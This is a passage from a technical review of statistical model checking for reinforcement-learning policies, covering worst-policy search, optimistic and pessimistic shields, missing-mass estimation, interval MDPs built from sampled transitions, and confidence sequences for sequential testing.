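In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Henriques, Martins and colleagues search for the worst policy with a form of reinforcement learning. They start with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and sample runs from it. They then increase the probability of the actions that appear most often in runs with the bad outcome, and repeat. They test the resulting policy by sampling complete runs. If its probability of the bad outcome is above the threshold, they have found a counterexample. If not, they start again, and after a set number of failed attempts the algorithm returns "Probably True".

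In a model of 100 processes competing for a shared resource, with about 10³¹ states, the search found a policy with an estimated probability of 0.987 of causing a conflict, close to the true maximum of 0.988. But every policy it finds gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and a failed search gives no upper bound. In a model of a network protocol, only some runs of the search found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.95, so the others wrongly returned "Probably True".

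Henriques and colleagues give a formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen confidence level, but it depends on the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which nobody knows. If that probability is one half, seven attempts reduce the chance of missing a counterexample to below 1%. If it is one in a hundred, getting below 1% takes 459 attempts.

A simpler approach is to draw policies at random. Storing an action for every possible history would take far too much memory, so *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) represents each policy by a single integer. At every step, the simulator hashes this integer together with the sequence of states so far and uses the result to seed a random number generator that picks the action. The same integer and history always lead to the same action. To estimate a policy's unsafe probability, the tester keeps the integer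 fixed and varies only the environment's randomness, as *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) explains. The tester can repeat this for many integers and keep the highest estimate.

In the three-state example, two of the eight deterministic memoryless policies attain the maximum of 0.5, so sampling policies at random would soon find one. But if a disaster requires 30 particular choices, each between two actions, only about one policy in a billion makes them all.

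Neither kind of search can replace the exact maximum in the restricted model. Either search would return a value at or below U, apart from sampling error, and that value could be lower than the learned policy's true unsafe probability.

### Other uses of "pessimistic" and "optimistic"

In reinforcement learning, "pessimistic" and "optimistic" often refer to uncertainty about the environment rather than the policy. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calculates the best and worst results that given policies could have under any still-plausible model of the environment. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "pessimistic safe set" for the states that confidence bounds certify as safe, and restricts exploration to this set.

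The optimistic and pessimistic shields of Heck and colleagues are closer to the restricted model, but they change what the agent does. A shield allows or replaces each action based only on information about the current run. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choices everywhere else, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it makes the most dangerous ones. In the three-state example, this means calculating L or U with only the states of the current run in Q. The shield allows an action if the bound, with that action included, is at most the threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes one of the safest actions.

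Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the learned policy, which plays a, d and f, proposes d after a run reaches s1. The optimistic shield allows d because L is 0.19, but the pessimistic shield replaces it with c because U is 0.23, even though the policy was already safe. The optimistic shield fails to correct the unsafe policy that plays a, d and e. It allows d in runs that reach s1, where L is 0.19, and e in runs that reach s2, where L is 0.05, so the policy's unsafe probability stays at 0.23.

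Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, the pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but may alter policies that were already safe, while the optimistic shield never alters a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. A tester who can query the policy before anyone uses it can avoid both errors. In this example, they can also query s2, find that the unsafe probability is 0.19, and leave the policy as it is.

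## Random policies and the actions a sample misses

One query fully shows what a policy does in a state only if the policy always picks the same action there. Many learned policies instead use a network to assign each action a probability and then draw an action at random, so a query shows only one of the actions the policy might take.

Suppose the learned policy in the three-state example still plays a in s0 and d in s1, but in s2 it plays f with probability 0.95 and e with probability 0.05. The risk in s2 is now 0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.12, which makes the unsafe probability 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.12 = 0.192. A tester who queries s2 twenty times misses e with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If they then remove e from the model, the pessimistic and optimistic bounds both equal 0.19, which is below the true value of 0.192.

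The error is small here because few runs reach s2 and e fails only half the time. If every run passed through s2 and e always failed, missing e would hide a risk of 0.045. In either case the two bounds are equal, so the tester gets no warning. Counting failures in complete runs avoids the problem, since every run includes the policy's random draws.

### Why a newly seen action can raise the bound

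With a deterministic policy, each answer removes actions from the model, so the pessimistic bound cannot rise. With a random policy, seeing f does not rule out e. A tester who keeps only the observed actions starts with an empty model and adds policies to it with each newly seen action, so the maximum can rise and the minimum can fall. When e first appears in the example, the pessimistic bound rises from 0.19, which was never a valid upper bound, to 0.23, because the worst policy in the enlarged model always plays e.

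If the model contains every action the policy might take, how often the policy takes each one does not affect soundness. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proves this for a fixed number of steps by showing that no controller limited to the permitted actions, even one that is random or has memory, can do worse than taking the worst permitted action in each state.

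In model checking, a permissive policy is a rule that allows several actions in a state. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe one way to build such a rule from a learned policy: group the values of one state feature, and allow every action the policy picks for any value in the same group. A model checker then computes best-case and worst-case bounds. These bounds can be wide because an action the policy takes once in twenty visits counts the same as one it takes every time.

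### Assuming a smallest action probability

Suppose the tester knows that the policy gives every action either probability zero or at least q. Then n samples miss a particular action that the policy does take with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. To keep this below an error probability δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

For q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 59 samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how often a learning algorithm must sample each transition of an unknown environment.

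With more states, the tester has to divide δ among all the actions they could miss, but the number of samples needed per state grows slowly. If each of 1,000 states has one such action, 194 samples per state are enough to find all of them with 95% confidence.

A value for q is harder to justify. Many networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability, however tiny. With q = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 samples per action instead of 59. If q is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for the environment's transitions, where the number of samples needed grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

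A vendor could make the assumption true by having the policy drop every action with probability below a cutoff and rescale the remaining probabilities. The guarantee would then apply to the altered policy, so the customer would have to run that version.

### Bounding the unseen probability

A tester who doesn't know q can still limit how much the unseen actions matter. If all n samples in a state show the same action, the probability of everything else is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

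m = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound for complete runs, with "some other action" in place of "failure". After 20 samples in s2, all of them f, m is 0.139 at 95% confidence. The pessimistic calculation assigns this probability to e, the worst action, so the risk in s2 is at most 0.861 · 0.1 + 0.139 · 0.5 ≈ 0.156. The upper bound on the unsafe probability is therefore 0.18 + 0.1 · 0.156 ≈ 0.196. The optimistic calculation assigns the unseen probability to the best action, which is f, so the lower bound stays at 0.19. The true value, 0.192, lies between the two bounds.

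More generally, let R(a) be the pessimistic risk after action a, averaged over the next states with one step fewer to go. If m is a valid bound on the unseen probability in state s, then

U(s, k) = (1 − m) · (largest R(a) among seen actions) + m · (largest R(a) among all actions).

The optimistic bound uses the smallest values instead. Setting m = 1 treats the state as unsampled, setting m = 0 gives the restricted model from the previous section, and values of m between 0 and 1 cover the cases in between.

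So far we have assumed the tester knows that the policy is deterministic in s0 and s1. If they don't, they can sample each of the three states 20 times and divide the 5% error probability equally among them. This raises m to 0.185, and the bounds become 0.146 and 0.197. The upper bound hardly changes because the unseen actions in s0 and s1 are not especially dangerous. In s1, action c is safer than d, and in s0, action b leads to s2, where the policy rarely plays e. The tester can still declare the policy safe at a threshold of 0.2.

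Even a sound statistical bound can rise when a new action appears. Suppose the first 20 samples in s2 show f and the 21st shows e. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for one occurrence in 21 samples limits the probability of e to 0.207, which raises the upper bound on the unsafe probability from 0.196 to 0.198. The earlier bound was still valid at its stated confidence level, provided the tester had planned to stop at 20 samples.

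### Missing mass

The formula for m applies only when every sample is the same action. Suppose a policy picks uniformly among 1,000 actions. Twenty samples can include at most 20 of them, so the unsampled actions have at least 98% of the probability, and a bound of 0.139 would be far too low. Statisticians call the total probability of the outcomes missing from a sample its missing mass.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the usual estimate while trying to break the Enigma cipher (Painsky, 2022, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*). It is the number of actions seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. For the policy with 1,000 actions, almost all of the 20 samples show different actions, so the estimate is close to 1, as is the true value.

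*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains why this works. Suppose we hold out one sample and call it new if none of the others has the same value. Whether it is new gives a crude estimate of the chance that a fresh sample would be new, and averaging over every choice of held-out sample makes the estimate less crude. A held-out sample is new exactly when its value occurs only once, so the average is the Good–Turing estimate.

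By the same idea, the total probability of the actions seen exactly k times is roughly (k + 1)/n times the number of actions seen k + 1 times. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves that the worst-case mean squared error is of order √k/n for k up to n/2. The same holds for the harder problem of estimating the chance of landing near an action seen exactly k times, which matters when many actions are near-duplicates.

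Good–Turing gives an estimate of the missing mass, not a bound on it. If 20 samples in s2 all show f, no action occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 0, although e has probability 0.05. If one of the 20 samples shows e instead, the estimate is 0.05, even though no action is missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that the missing mass is zero, and notes that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every distribution.

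The absolute error in estimating the missing mass shrinks slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the lowest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator can achieve is between 0.25/n and 0.617/n. With 1,000 samples, the typical error for the hardest distributions is 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, which is too large for a tester who wants to show that a policy fails less than once in a thousand runs.

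A tester can get a sound bound simply by splitting the samples. The tester lists the actions that occur in one batch, then draws a fresh batch and counts the samples whose actions are not on the list. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound computed from that count limits the total probability of unlisted actions. If none of 59 fresh samples falls outside the list, that probability is at most 5% with 95% confidence, however many actions the policy has.

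Sometimes only one unseen action is dangerous. Assigning it the whole missing mass is then too pessimistic, and bounding each unseen action's probability separately helps. The obvious method divides the error probability by the number of possible actions, so the bound gets worse as that number grows. Painsky derives a bound that does not depend on the number of actions. With 1,000 samples, his formula gives 95% confidence that no unseen action has a probability above about 0.8%.

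When a policy outputs a steering angle or a motor torque, no two samples are exactly alike, so the Good–Turing estimate is always 1. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* extends the estimate by counting a sample as new only if it lies further than a chosen distance from all the others. This extension is useful for safety only if nearby actions have similar consequences, which may not be true when steering near a cliff edge.

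### How errors add up over many steps

Sampling usually gives the tester only an approximate action distribution in each state. Researchers measure its error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the approximate and true distributions give to the same set of actions. For example, if the tester believes that the policy always plays f in s2, but it plays e with probability 0.05, the total variation distance in s2 is 0.05.

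If the distance is at most ε in every state, the probabilities of an unsafe event within H steps differ by at most H · ε. To see this, imagine running the true policy and its approximation side by side from the same state:

1. The two distributions share at least 1 − ε of their probability. One can therefore draw the two actions together so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε, while each run still follows its own policy exactly.
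2. If the actions are equal, one random draw from the environment can decide the next state of both runs, so they stay together.
3. The runs are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Only runs that have separated can differ in whether they fail, so the two unsafe probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than H · ε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ for Markov chains in general and show that it cannot be improved. Two policies attain the bound, for example, when one never takes a fatal action and the other takes it with probability ε at every step.

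For most policies the bound is loose because it does not depend on how often runs reach a state or how much worse the missed action is there. In the three-state example, the bound allows an error of 2 · 0.05 = 0.1. But only one run in ten reaches s2, and e is 0.4 riskier than f, so the actual error is 0.1 · 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.002. This is a good reason to take most of the samples in states that the policy visits often and where the choice of action matters.

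Long horizons require many samples. To guarantee an error below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be 0.00001. Confirming this ε at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 samples in a state, even if they all show the same action. With no limit on the number of steps, the bound is useless. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem in the field, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly exaggerate the risk.

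Reinforcement learning researchers call the argument the simulation lemma. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a case where the lemma gives no information. A recovery controller takes over in unsafe states and always picks one exact action, while the learned policy draws its action from a continuous range. The learned policy has probability zero of picking that exact action, so the distance between the two is 1, however similarly they behave.

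The policy-ratio bound of Cloete and colleagues is much tighter when the old risk is small, because it multiplies that risk instead of adding to it. With a ratio of 1.01 over 100 steps, the unsafe probability could rise by as much as 0.63 under the total variation argument, but could grow at most 2.7-fold under the ratio bound. However, the ratio bound can't cover missed actions, because the tester has recorded a probability of zero for e and no finite multiple of zero reaches 0.05.

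### Reading the probabilities from the network

The tester can skip this estimation if the network exposes its action probabilities. The tester can then weight each action's transitions by its probability, as in any Markov chain built from a random policy, and three queries give exactly 0.192.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did this for neural networks. Their method starts at the initial state, queries the network for the action probabilities, follows every action with a probability above zero, and repeats this in each new state it reaches. The size of the network doesn't matter because the method only queries it, whereas some earlier methods, including interval abstractions of random neural policies, have to analyse the network itself.

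They compared the results with an older method in COOL-MC, the tool that Gross later used for the blood bank. The older method followed only the most likely action in each state. The test policies were trained with PPO, a common algorithm whose policies are random. These policies controlled a chicken crossing a road (Freeway), a climber dodging falling objects (Crazy Climber) and an agent avoiding two moving obstacles (Avoidance).

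| Event | Probability, likeliest action | Probability, all actions | States, likeliest action | States, all actions | Seconds, likeliest action | Seconds, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Freeway: turns back | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21 | 272 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 | 1,325 |

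In Crazy Climber, the older method gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability under the random policy is 1.0. The missing step limit likely explains the 1.0, since even a small recurring chance of a fatal move then adds up to certainty. The figure would be the same for a climber who falls within a minute and one who lasts a million steps, so it is less damning than it looks. The probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps would have been more informative.

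In the other three tests, the two methods agreed to the precision given. But a tester with only the likeliest-action model could not have known whether the methods would agree. Gross and Spieker also trained only one policy per game, so the results don't show how often the shortcut fails.

In every test, the random policy could reach all the states in the complete MDP, so building only the reachable part did not make the model smaller. In Avoidance, the exact method took almost 900 times as long as following the most likely action. Checking the complete MDP without a policy took two seconds or less because it required no network queries, but it gives only the maximum probability over all policies, which was 1.0 in all four tests.

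Later work with the tool has mostly returned to verifying one action per state. The blood-bank policy was also trained with PPO, but Gross defined and verified it as a deterministic policy, so the 2.9% risk of running out of platelets doesn't automatically apply to a hospital that samples its orders from the network's action probabilities. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) also build a Markov chain from a single action in each reachable state.

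Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied the tool to language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action. Access to the models' output probabilities might have made the exact method possible, but the software that ran the models did not provide it.

Removing the randomness is a good solution if the policy also runs without it in use. The tester can then go back to querying each state once and computing bounds that need no confidence level. If the operator later turns the randomness back on, for example because the policy gets stuck without it, those bounds no longer apply.

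## Environments whose probabilities must be estimated

Querying a policy shows which actions it takes, but not what those actions lead to. If the MDP is known, the tester can look up the transition probabilities. For a real robot or hospital, the probabilities are unknown, so the tester has to estimate them from observed transitions. Most methods assume that the tester knows which next states each action can lead to. Without that knowledge, the tester needs a further assumption, such as a lower bound (p_min) on the nonzero transition probabilities.

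### From counts to an interval MDP

Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), in *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access*, use what has become the standard procedure:

1. Record every transition. Let n(s, a) be the number of times that action a occurred in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to s′.
2. Estimate the probability of moving to s′ as n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a).
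3. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width is √(ln(2/η) / (2n(s, a))), where η is the error probability allowed for this one interval.
4. Cut off any part of the interval that lies outside the possible range. An action that nobody has tried gets the whole range.

The result is an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability only as a range between two numbers. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within these ranges. If every range contains the true probability, the real environment is one of these MDPs.

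Suppose the tester in the three-state example doesn't know the probabilities and records 1,000 runs of the learned policy, which plays a, d and f. Each of these actions has two possible results, so an interval for one result also gives the interval for the other. The tester therefore needs three intervals and allows each a third of the 5% error probability:

| Transition | Count | Estimate | Interval |
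|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1, under a | 900 of 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.851 to 0.949 |
| s1 to failure, under d | 180 of 900 | 0.2 | 0.148 to 0.252 |
| s2 to failure, under f | 10 of 100 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.255 |

The last interval is the widest because only 100 runs passed through s2.

### Value iteration with an adversary and a helper

To get the pessimistic bound, imagine an adversary who may choose any probabilities inside the intervals, as long as they add up to 1 for each action. The recursion becomes

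U(s, k) = max over a, max over p, of the sum of p(s′) · U(s′, k − 1),

where a ranges over the actions still available in s and p over the probabilities that fit the intervals for s and a. For the optimistic bound, L(s, k), a helper chooses instead, and both maxima become minima. In a state where the tester has queried a deterministic policy, only one action is available, so only the choice of p remains.

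The adversary's best choice is easy to compute. It gives every next state the lower end of its probability interval, then assigns the remaining probability in order from the riskiest state to the safest, filling each state to its upper end before moving to the next. The helper's best choice follows the same procedure but starts with the safest state.

For example, suppose an action has three possible next states:

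| Next state | Risk | Interval | Adversary's choice | Helper's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| y | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| z | 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The lower ends add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. The adversary gives 0.10 to x and the remaining 0.15 to y, so the risk is 0.15 · 1 + 0.35 · 0.4 = 0.29. The helper gives 0.20 to z and 0.05 to y, so the risk is 0.05 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.15.

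In the three-state example, the adversary sets the risk to 0.252 in s1 and 0.255 in s2, while the helper sets it to 0.148 and 0. Both send as many runs to s2 as the intervals allow, because the tester knows least about that state, which lets the adversary set its highest risk there and the helper its lowest. The pessimistic bound is therefore 0.851 · 0.252 + 0.149 · 0.255 ≈ 0.252, and the optimistic bound is 0.851 · 0.148 ≈ 0.126.

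The true value, 0.19, lies between the bounds, as it must whenever all three intervals contain the true probabilities. The adversary could have chosen those probabilities, so its result is at least as bad as the true value, and the helper's result is at least as good for the same reason. The bounds therefore hold with 95% confidence.

Safety bounds computed from intervals of transition probabilities can be wider than necessary, because the adversary may choose new probabilities within the intervals at every step, whereas the real ones stay fixed. The adversary also chooses separately for each state and action. If wind causes a drone to drift in many states, the adversary can choose probabilities that correspond to strong wind in one state and none in the next. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, reduce this problem by pooling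 the counts of transitions known to share the same probability, which gives each of these transitions a narrower interval.

The same recursion handles uncertainty about the policy. Suppose the counts come from another controller's log, and the tester has queried the new policy in s0 and s1 but not in s2. The adversary may then choose e in s2. Nobody has observed e, so its failure probability could be as high as 1, and the pessimistic bound rises to 0.851 · 0.252 + 0.149 · 1 ≈ 0.363.

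### When estimating transitions pays off

If the tester ignores the transitions and only counts the 190 failures in the 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 0.147 to 0.233. This is narrower than the interval of 0.126 to 0.252 from estimating the transitions, although it uses less information, because the tester estimates one probability instead of three and doesn't have to assume that all three estimates err in the same direction.

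Complete runs are therefore often the better choice for one fixed policy that the tester can run from the start as often as they like. But transition counts describe the environment, not the policy, so the same counts can bound any number of policies. They can also come from another policy's log, if that log covers the actions that matter. The older controller that always played b in s0 never tried a or reached s1, so its log gives bounds of 0 and 1 for the new policy.

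Transition counts can also help with very rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three faults in a row, each with probability 1%, and the run ends safely otherwise. The unsafe probability is then one in a million. If a simulator can start in any state, the tester can sample each stage 10,000 times. With about 100 faults at each stage, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds are roughly 1.24% each, so the bound on the unsafe probability is 0.0124³, or about two in a million. Getting the same bound from complete runs would take about 1.6 million of them without a failure, compared with 30,000 samples here. If every run has to begin in the initial state, only one run in 10,000 reaches the third stage, so collecting the same samples takes about 100 million runs.

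### Dividing the permitted error

The bounds are guaranteed only if every interval is correct. If each of N intervals is wrong with probability at most η, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most N · η, whether or not the errors are independent. Baier and colleagues therefore set η = δ/N, where δ is the total error probability and N is the number of transitions that belong to actions with more than one possible next state.

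Dividing the allowed error probability among the intervals increases the samples needed for each one only slowly, because the number Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the logarithm of 1/η. For the same width, each of 1,000 intervals needs about 2.9 times as many samples as a single interval at 95% confidence, and each of a million needs about 4.7 times as many. A large model requires many samples mainly because every action in every relevant state needs its own.

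A tester who has already queried the policy can save some of this by leaving out actions that the policy doesn't take. They have to decide which actions to leave out before looking at the counts, because otherwise they could drop whichever intervals look unfavourable.

### How much the standard procedure wastes

In 2024, standard practice was to divide the error equally among all transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how many samples this wastes. They compared Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval and the corrected Wilson interval. They ruled out several well-known alternatives, including the uncorrected Wilson interval, because these reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities.

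They also looked for estimates that the tester can skip or combine:

- An action with only one possible next state needs no estimate, and one with two needs a single interval. With three or more, this shortcut stops working, because the last probability inherits the errors of all the others.
- Samples from different actions are independent, so the tester can multiply their confidence levels instead of adding their error probabilities.
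- If a state can be entered in only one way, the tester can estimate the probability of two consecutive moves directly instead of estimating each move.
- In some groups of states, a policy can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever the exact probabilities are. All states in such a group have the same maximum probability of reaching a target, so the moves inside the group need no estimates. This doesn't carry over to a given policy, which may not move around the group in that way.
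- If the unsafe event is certain or impossible from a state, the list of possible transitions is enough to show it.

The first test asked how many samples it takes to estimate every transition to a chosen precision, assuming the worst case, in which the probabilities are near one half. The table shows the number of samples the standard procedure needs, divided by the number needed with each improvement:

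| Improvement | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson interval | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Corrected Wilson interval | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Actions with one or two next states | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Combining consecutive moves | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| Merging groups of states | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| All of these, with the Wilson interval | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
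| Skipping whatever a given target makes irrelevant | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

Most of the gains are modest unless the tester specifies the event of interest. A few extreme cases dominate the average of 90.59 in the last row.

The second test measured the effect on the final bounds. Meggendorfer and colleagues collected a fixed set of samples for each of nine problems and computed bounds with the standard procedure. They then looked for the smallest part of the same data that gave equally precise bounds with their improvements. In six problems, less than a tenth of the data was enough. For Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose network addresses, 112 samples were enough instead of 8,880, and in a version with a deadline, 455 instead of 61,140. The smallest saving was about half the samples.

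Some of these savings are for estimates too imprecise to be useful. In one model of a wireless network, the standard procedure took 2.5 million samples to reach a precision of 0.91, and the improved procedure took 179,000. That precision is almost uninformative for a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

The worst-case figures in the table also understate how much a better interval can help with safety, where the important probabilities are usually small. If a transition never occurs in the samples, a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval requires 368 samples to show that its probability is at most 1%, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 50 times as many.

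Combining consecutive moves also explains why counting complete runs worked so well in the three-state example. Meggendorfer and colleagues generalise the idea to whole regions. The tester estimates only where a run leaves the region, separately for each entry point and each combination of actions inside. If the region is the entire model, this amounts to counting failures. They found no larger region in their test models where this saved samples, but they were bounding the best result over all policies, which allows many combinations of actions. A deterministic policy whose actions are known has only one combination, so the method should save samples more often.

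### What later work uses

Schnitzer and colleagues use the corrected Wilson interval and divide the error among only the unknown transitions. The environment in their problem also varies, as when a drone flies in different weather each day. They draw 600 environments for most of their tests, train a policy on half of them and build an interval MDP for each of the others. Each interval MDP gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment. They take the lowest of these bounds and limit the probability that the policy does worse than this bound in a new environment.

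For the drone, the policy's true probability of reaching its goal in the worst test environment was 0.711, and the interval MDPs gave a guarantee of 0.710. With 99% confidence, the probability that the policy would do worse than this guarantee in a new environment was at most 2.7%, and it did so in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. If the performance in all 300 test environments had been known exactly, the zero-failure bound would have been 1.5%, so allowing for the possibility of wrong intervals nearly doubled it. Getting a guarantee this close to the true value took up to a million runs in each environment, which is realistic in a simulator but not with a real drone.

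### Checking again until the result is good

All the intervals so far are for a tester who decides in advance how much data to collect. In practice, testers who get an inconclusive result tend to collect more data and recompute the interval.

The numbers of runs that GS and colleagues calculated for CORE-RL show what can go wrong. Suppose a tester wants to certify with 90% confidence that a policy's unsafe probability is at most 5%. The tester checks at each point in the table below and stops as soon as the policy passes. The true unsafe probability is exactly 5%, so the policy should pass at most 10% of the time.

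| Check after | Passes with | Probability of having passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 45 runs | no failures | 9.9% |
| 77 runs | at most 1 failure | 14.5% |
| 105 runs | at most 2 failures | 17.6% |
| 132 runs | at most 3 failures | 19.9% |

To pass the second check after missing the first, the policy has to fail exactly once in the first 45 runs and never in the next 32. This has probability 45 · 0.05 · 0.95⁷⁶, or 4.6%, which adds to the 9.9% from the first check. After four checks, the error probability is twice what the tester intended.

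A tester who keeps sampling until this policy passes will eventually pass it with probability 1. The interval's half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of the running average shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n). The average therefore eventually strays far enough that the interval misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this affects the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson. For some true probabilities, the chance that such an interval contains the true value at every sample size is zero.

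Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is harmless for a single Hoeffding interval, because its width depends only on the number of samples. This reasoning does not apply to a Clopper-Pearson interval or to the two bounds from an interval MDP, because the width of the interval and the gap between the bounds also depend on the results.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, most published algorithms for estimating MDPs make this mistake, which invalidates their correctness proofs. One of these algorithms is by Baier and colleagues, including Patrick Wienhöft, who also co-wrote the Kueffner paper. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs reliably gave wrong answers, because Hoeffding's intervals are wide enough to leave a large margin. Replacing them with narrower intervals to save samples increases the risk of wrong answers.

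The problem also arises outside interval MDPs. Stephan Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, gives the example of a player who wants to know from records of a friend's games whether the player's own strategy would do better. If the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, the player may want to wait for more games and compare again, but the sample size would then depend on the results. With ordinary intervals, the player would have to start again with new games.

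### Confidence sequences

One solution is to divide the error probability among the checks as well. A tester who plans four checks and allows a total error of 10% can give each check 2.5%. The first check then needs 72 clean runs instead of 45.

If the number of checks isn't fixed in advance, the shares must shrink so that their sum never exceeds the total. The tester can halve the share each time, which gives 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, or give check i a share of 6/(π²i²) of the total, which gives 6.1%, 1.5%, 0.7% and so on. The second schedule eventually shrinks much more slowly. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with halving and evenly spaced checks, the width of the intervals never shrinks to zero. For example, a tester who applies Hoeffding's inequality after every 100 samples can never get the half-width below 0.059. Halving works if the tester also waits longer and longer between checks.

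Dividing the error in this way is wasteful, because it treats each check as a separate experiment even though consecutive checks share most of their data. A confidence sequence accounts for this overlap. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ *all* of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop for any reason.

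One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value q for the unsafe probability:

1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1.
2. Before each run, they use the earlier results to predict the probability r that the run will fail.
3. If the run fails, they multiply their capital by r/q. If it ends safely, they multiply it by (1 − r)/(1 − q).
4. The tester rules out q once the capital exceeds 1/δ. The values that remain form the interval.

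If q is the true value, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is q · (r/q) + (1 − q) · ((1 − r)/(1 − q)) = 1. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching a capital of 1/δ in such a game by δ, so the probability that the tester ever rules out the true value is also at most δ. A gambler who predicts well gains capital quickly when q is false, which makes the interval narrow.

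Kueffner and colleagues test a version in which the gambler begins with no preference between possible failure probabilities. After i safe runs and no failures, this gambler expects the next run to be safe with probability (i + 1)/(i + 2). After n safe runs their capital is 1 / ((n + 1) · (1 − q)ⁿ), so the upper bound is

1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n).

After 300 clean runs, the gambler's method gives an upper limit of 2.9% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.2% for a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. To certify a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, the gambler's method needs 142 clean runs. A single planned check needs 45, and checking after every run needs 274 if the error is divided among the checks using the slower schedule.

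Another reason to use confidence sequences in an MDP is that fixing the number of runs doesn't always fix the number of samples in each state. A run may return to a state more or less often depending on what happened there before. Confidence sequences are valid at every sample size, so they remain valid however many samples the runs produce.

### Measured savings

The usual procedure divides the error among the checks first and then, at each check, among the transitions. Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the error once among all state-action pairs and give each pair its own confidence sequence. The algorithm can then update the bounds after any new sample and use them to decide where to sample next.

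In their best method, ValueTest, the gambler bets against a complete set of next-state probabilities, and the adversary or helper chooses among all the sets that the tester hasn't ruled out. Because ValueTest doesn't build an interval for each transition, it doesn't have to divide the error again among the next states. The helper gives each next state s′ a probability proportional to n(s, a, s′) / (c + L(s′)), and a one-dimensional search finds the constant c.

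Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single actions with up to 50 possible next states and 100,000 samples. ValueTest was always among the most precise methods. It sometimes gave a narrower range than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole error probability on one check, because those intervals must cover each transition separately.

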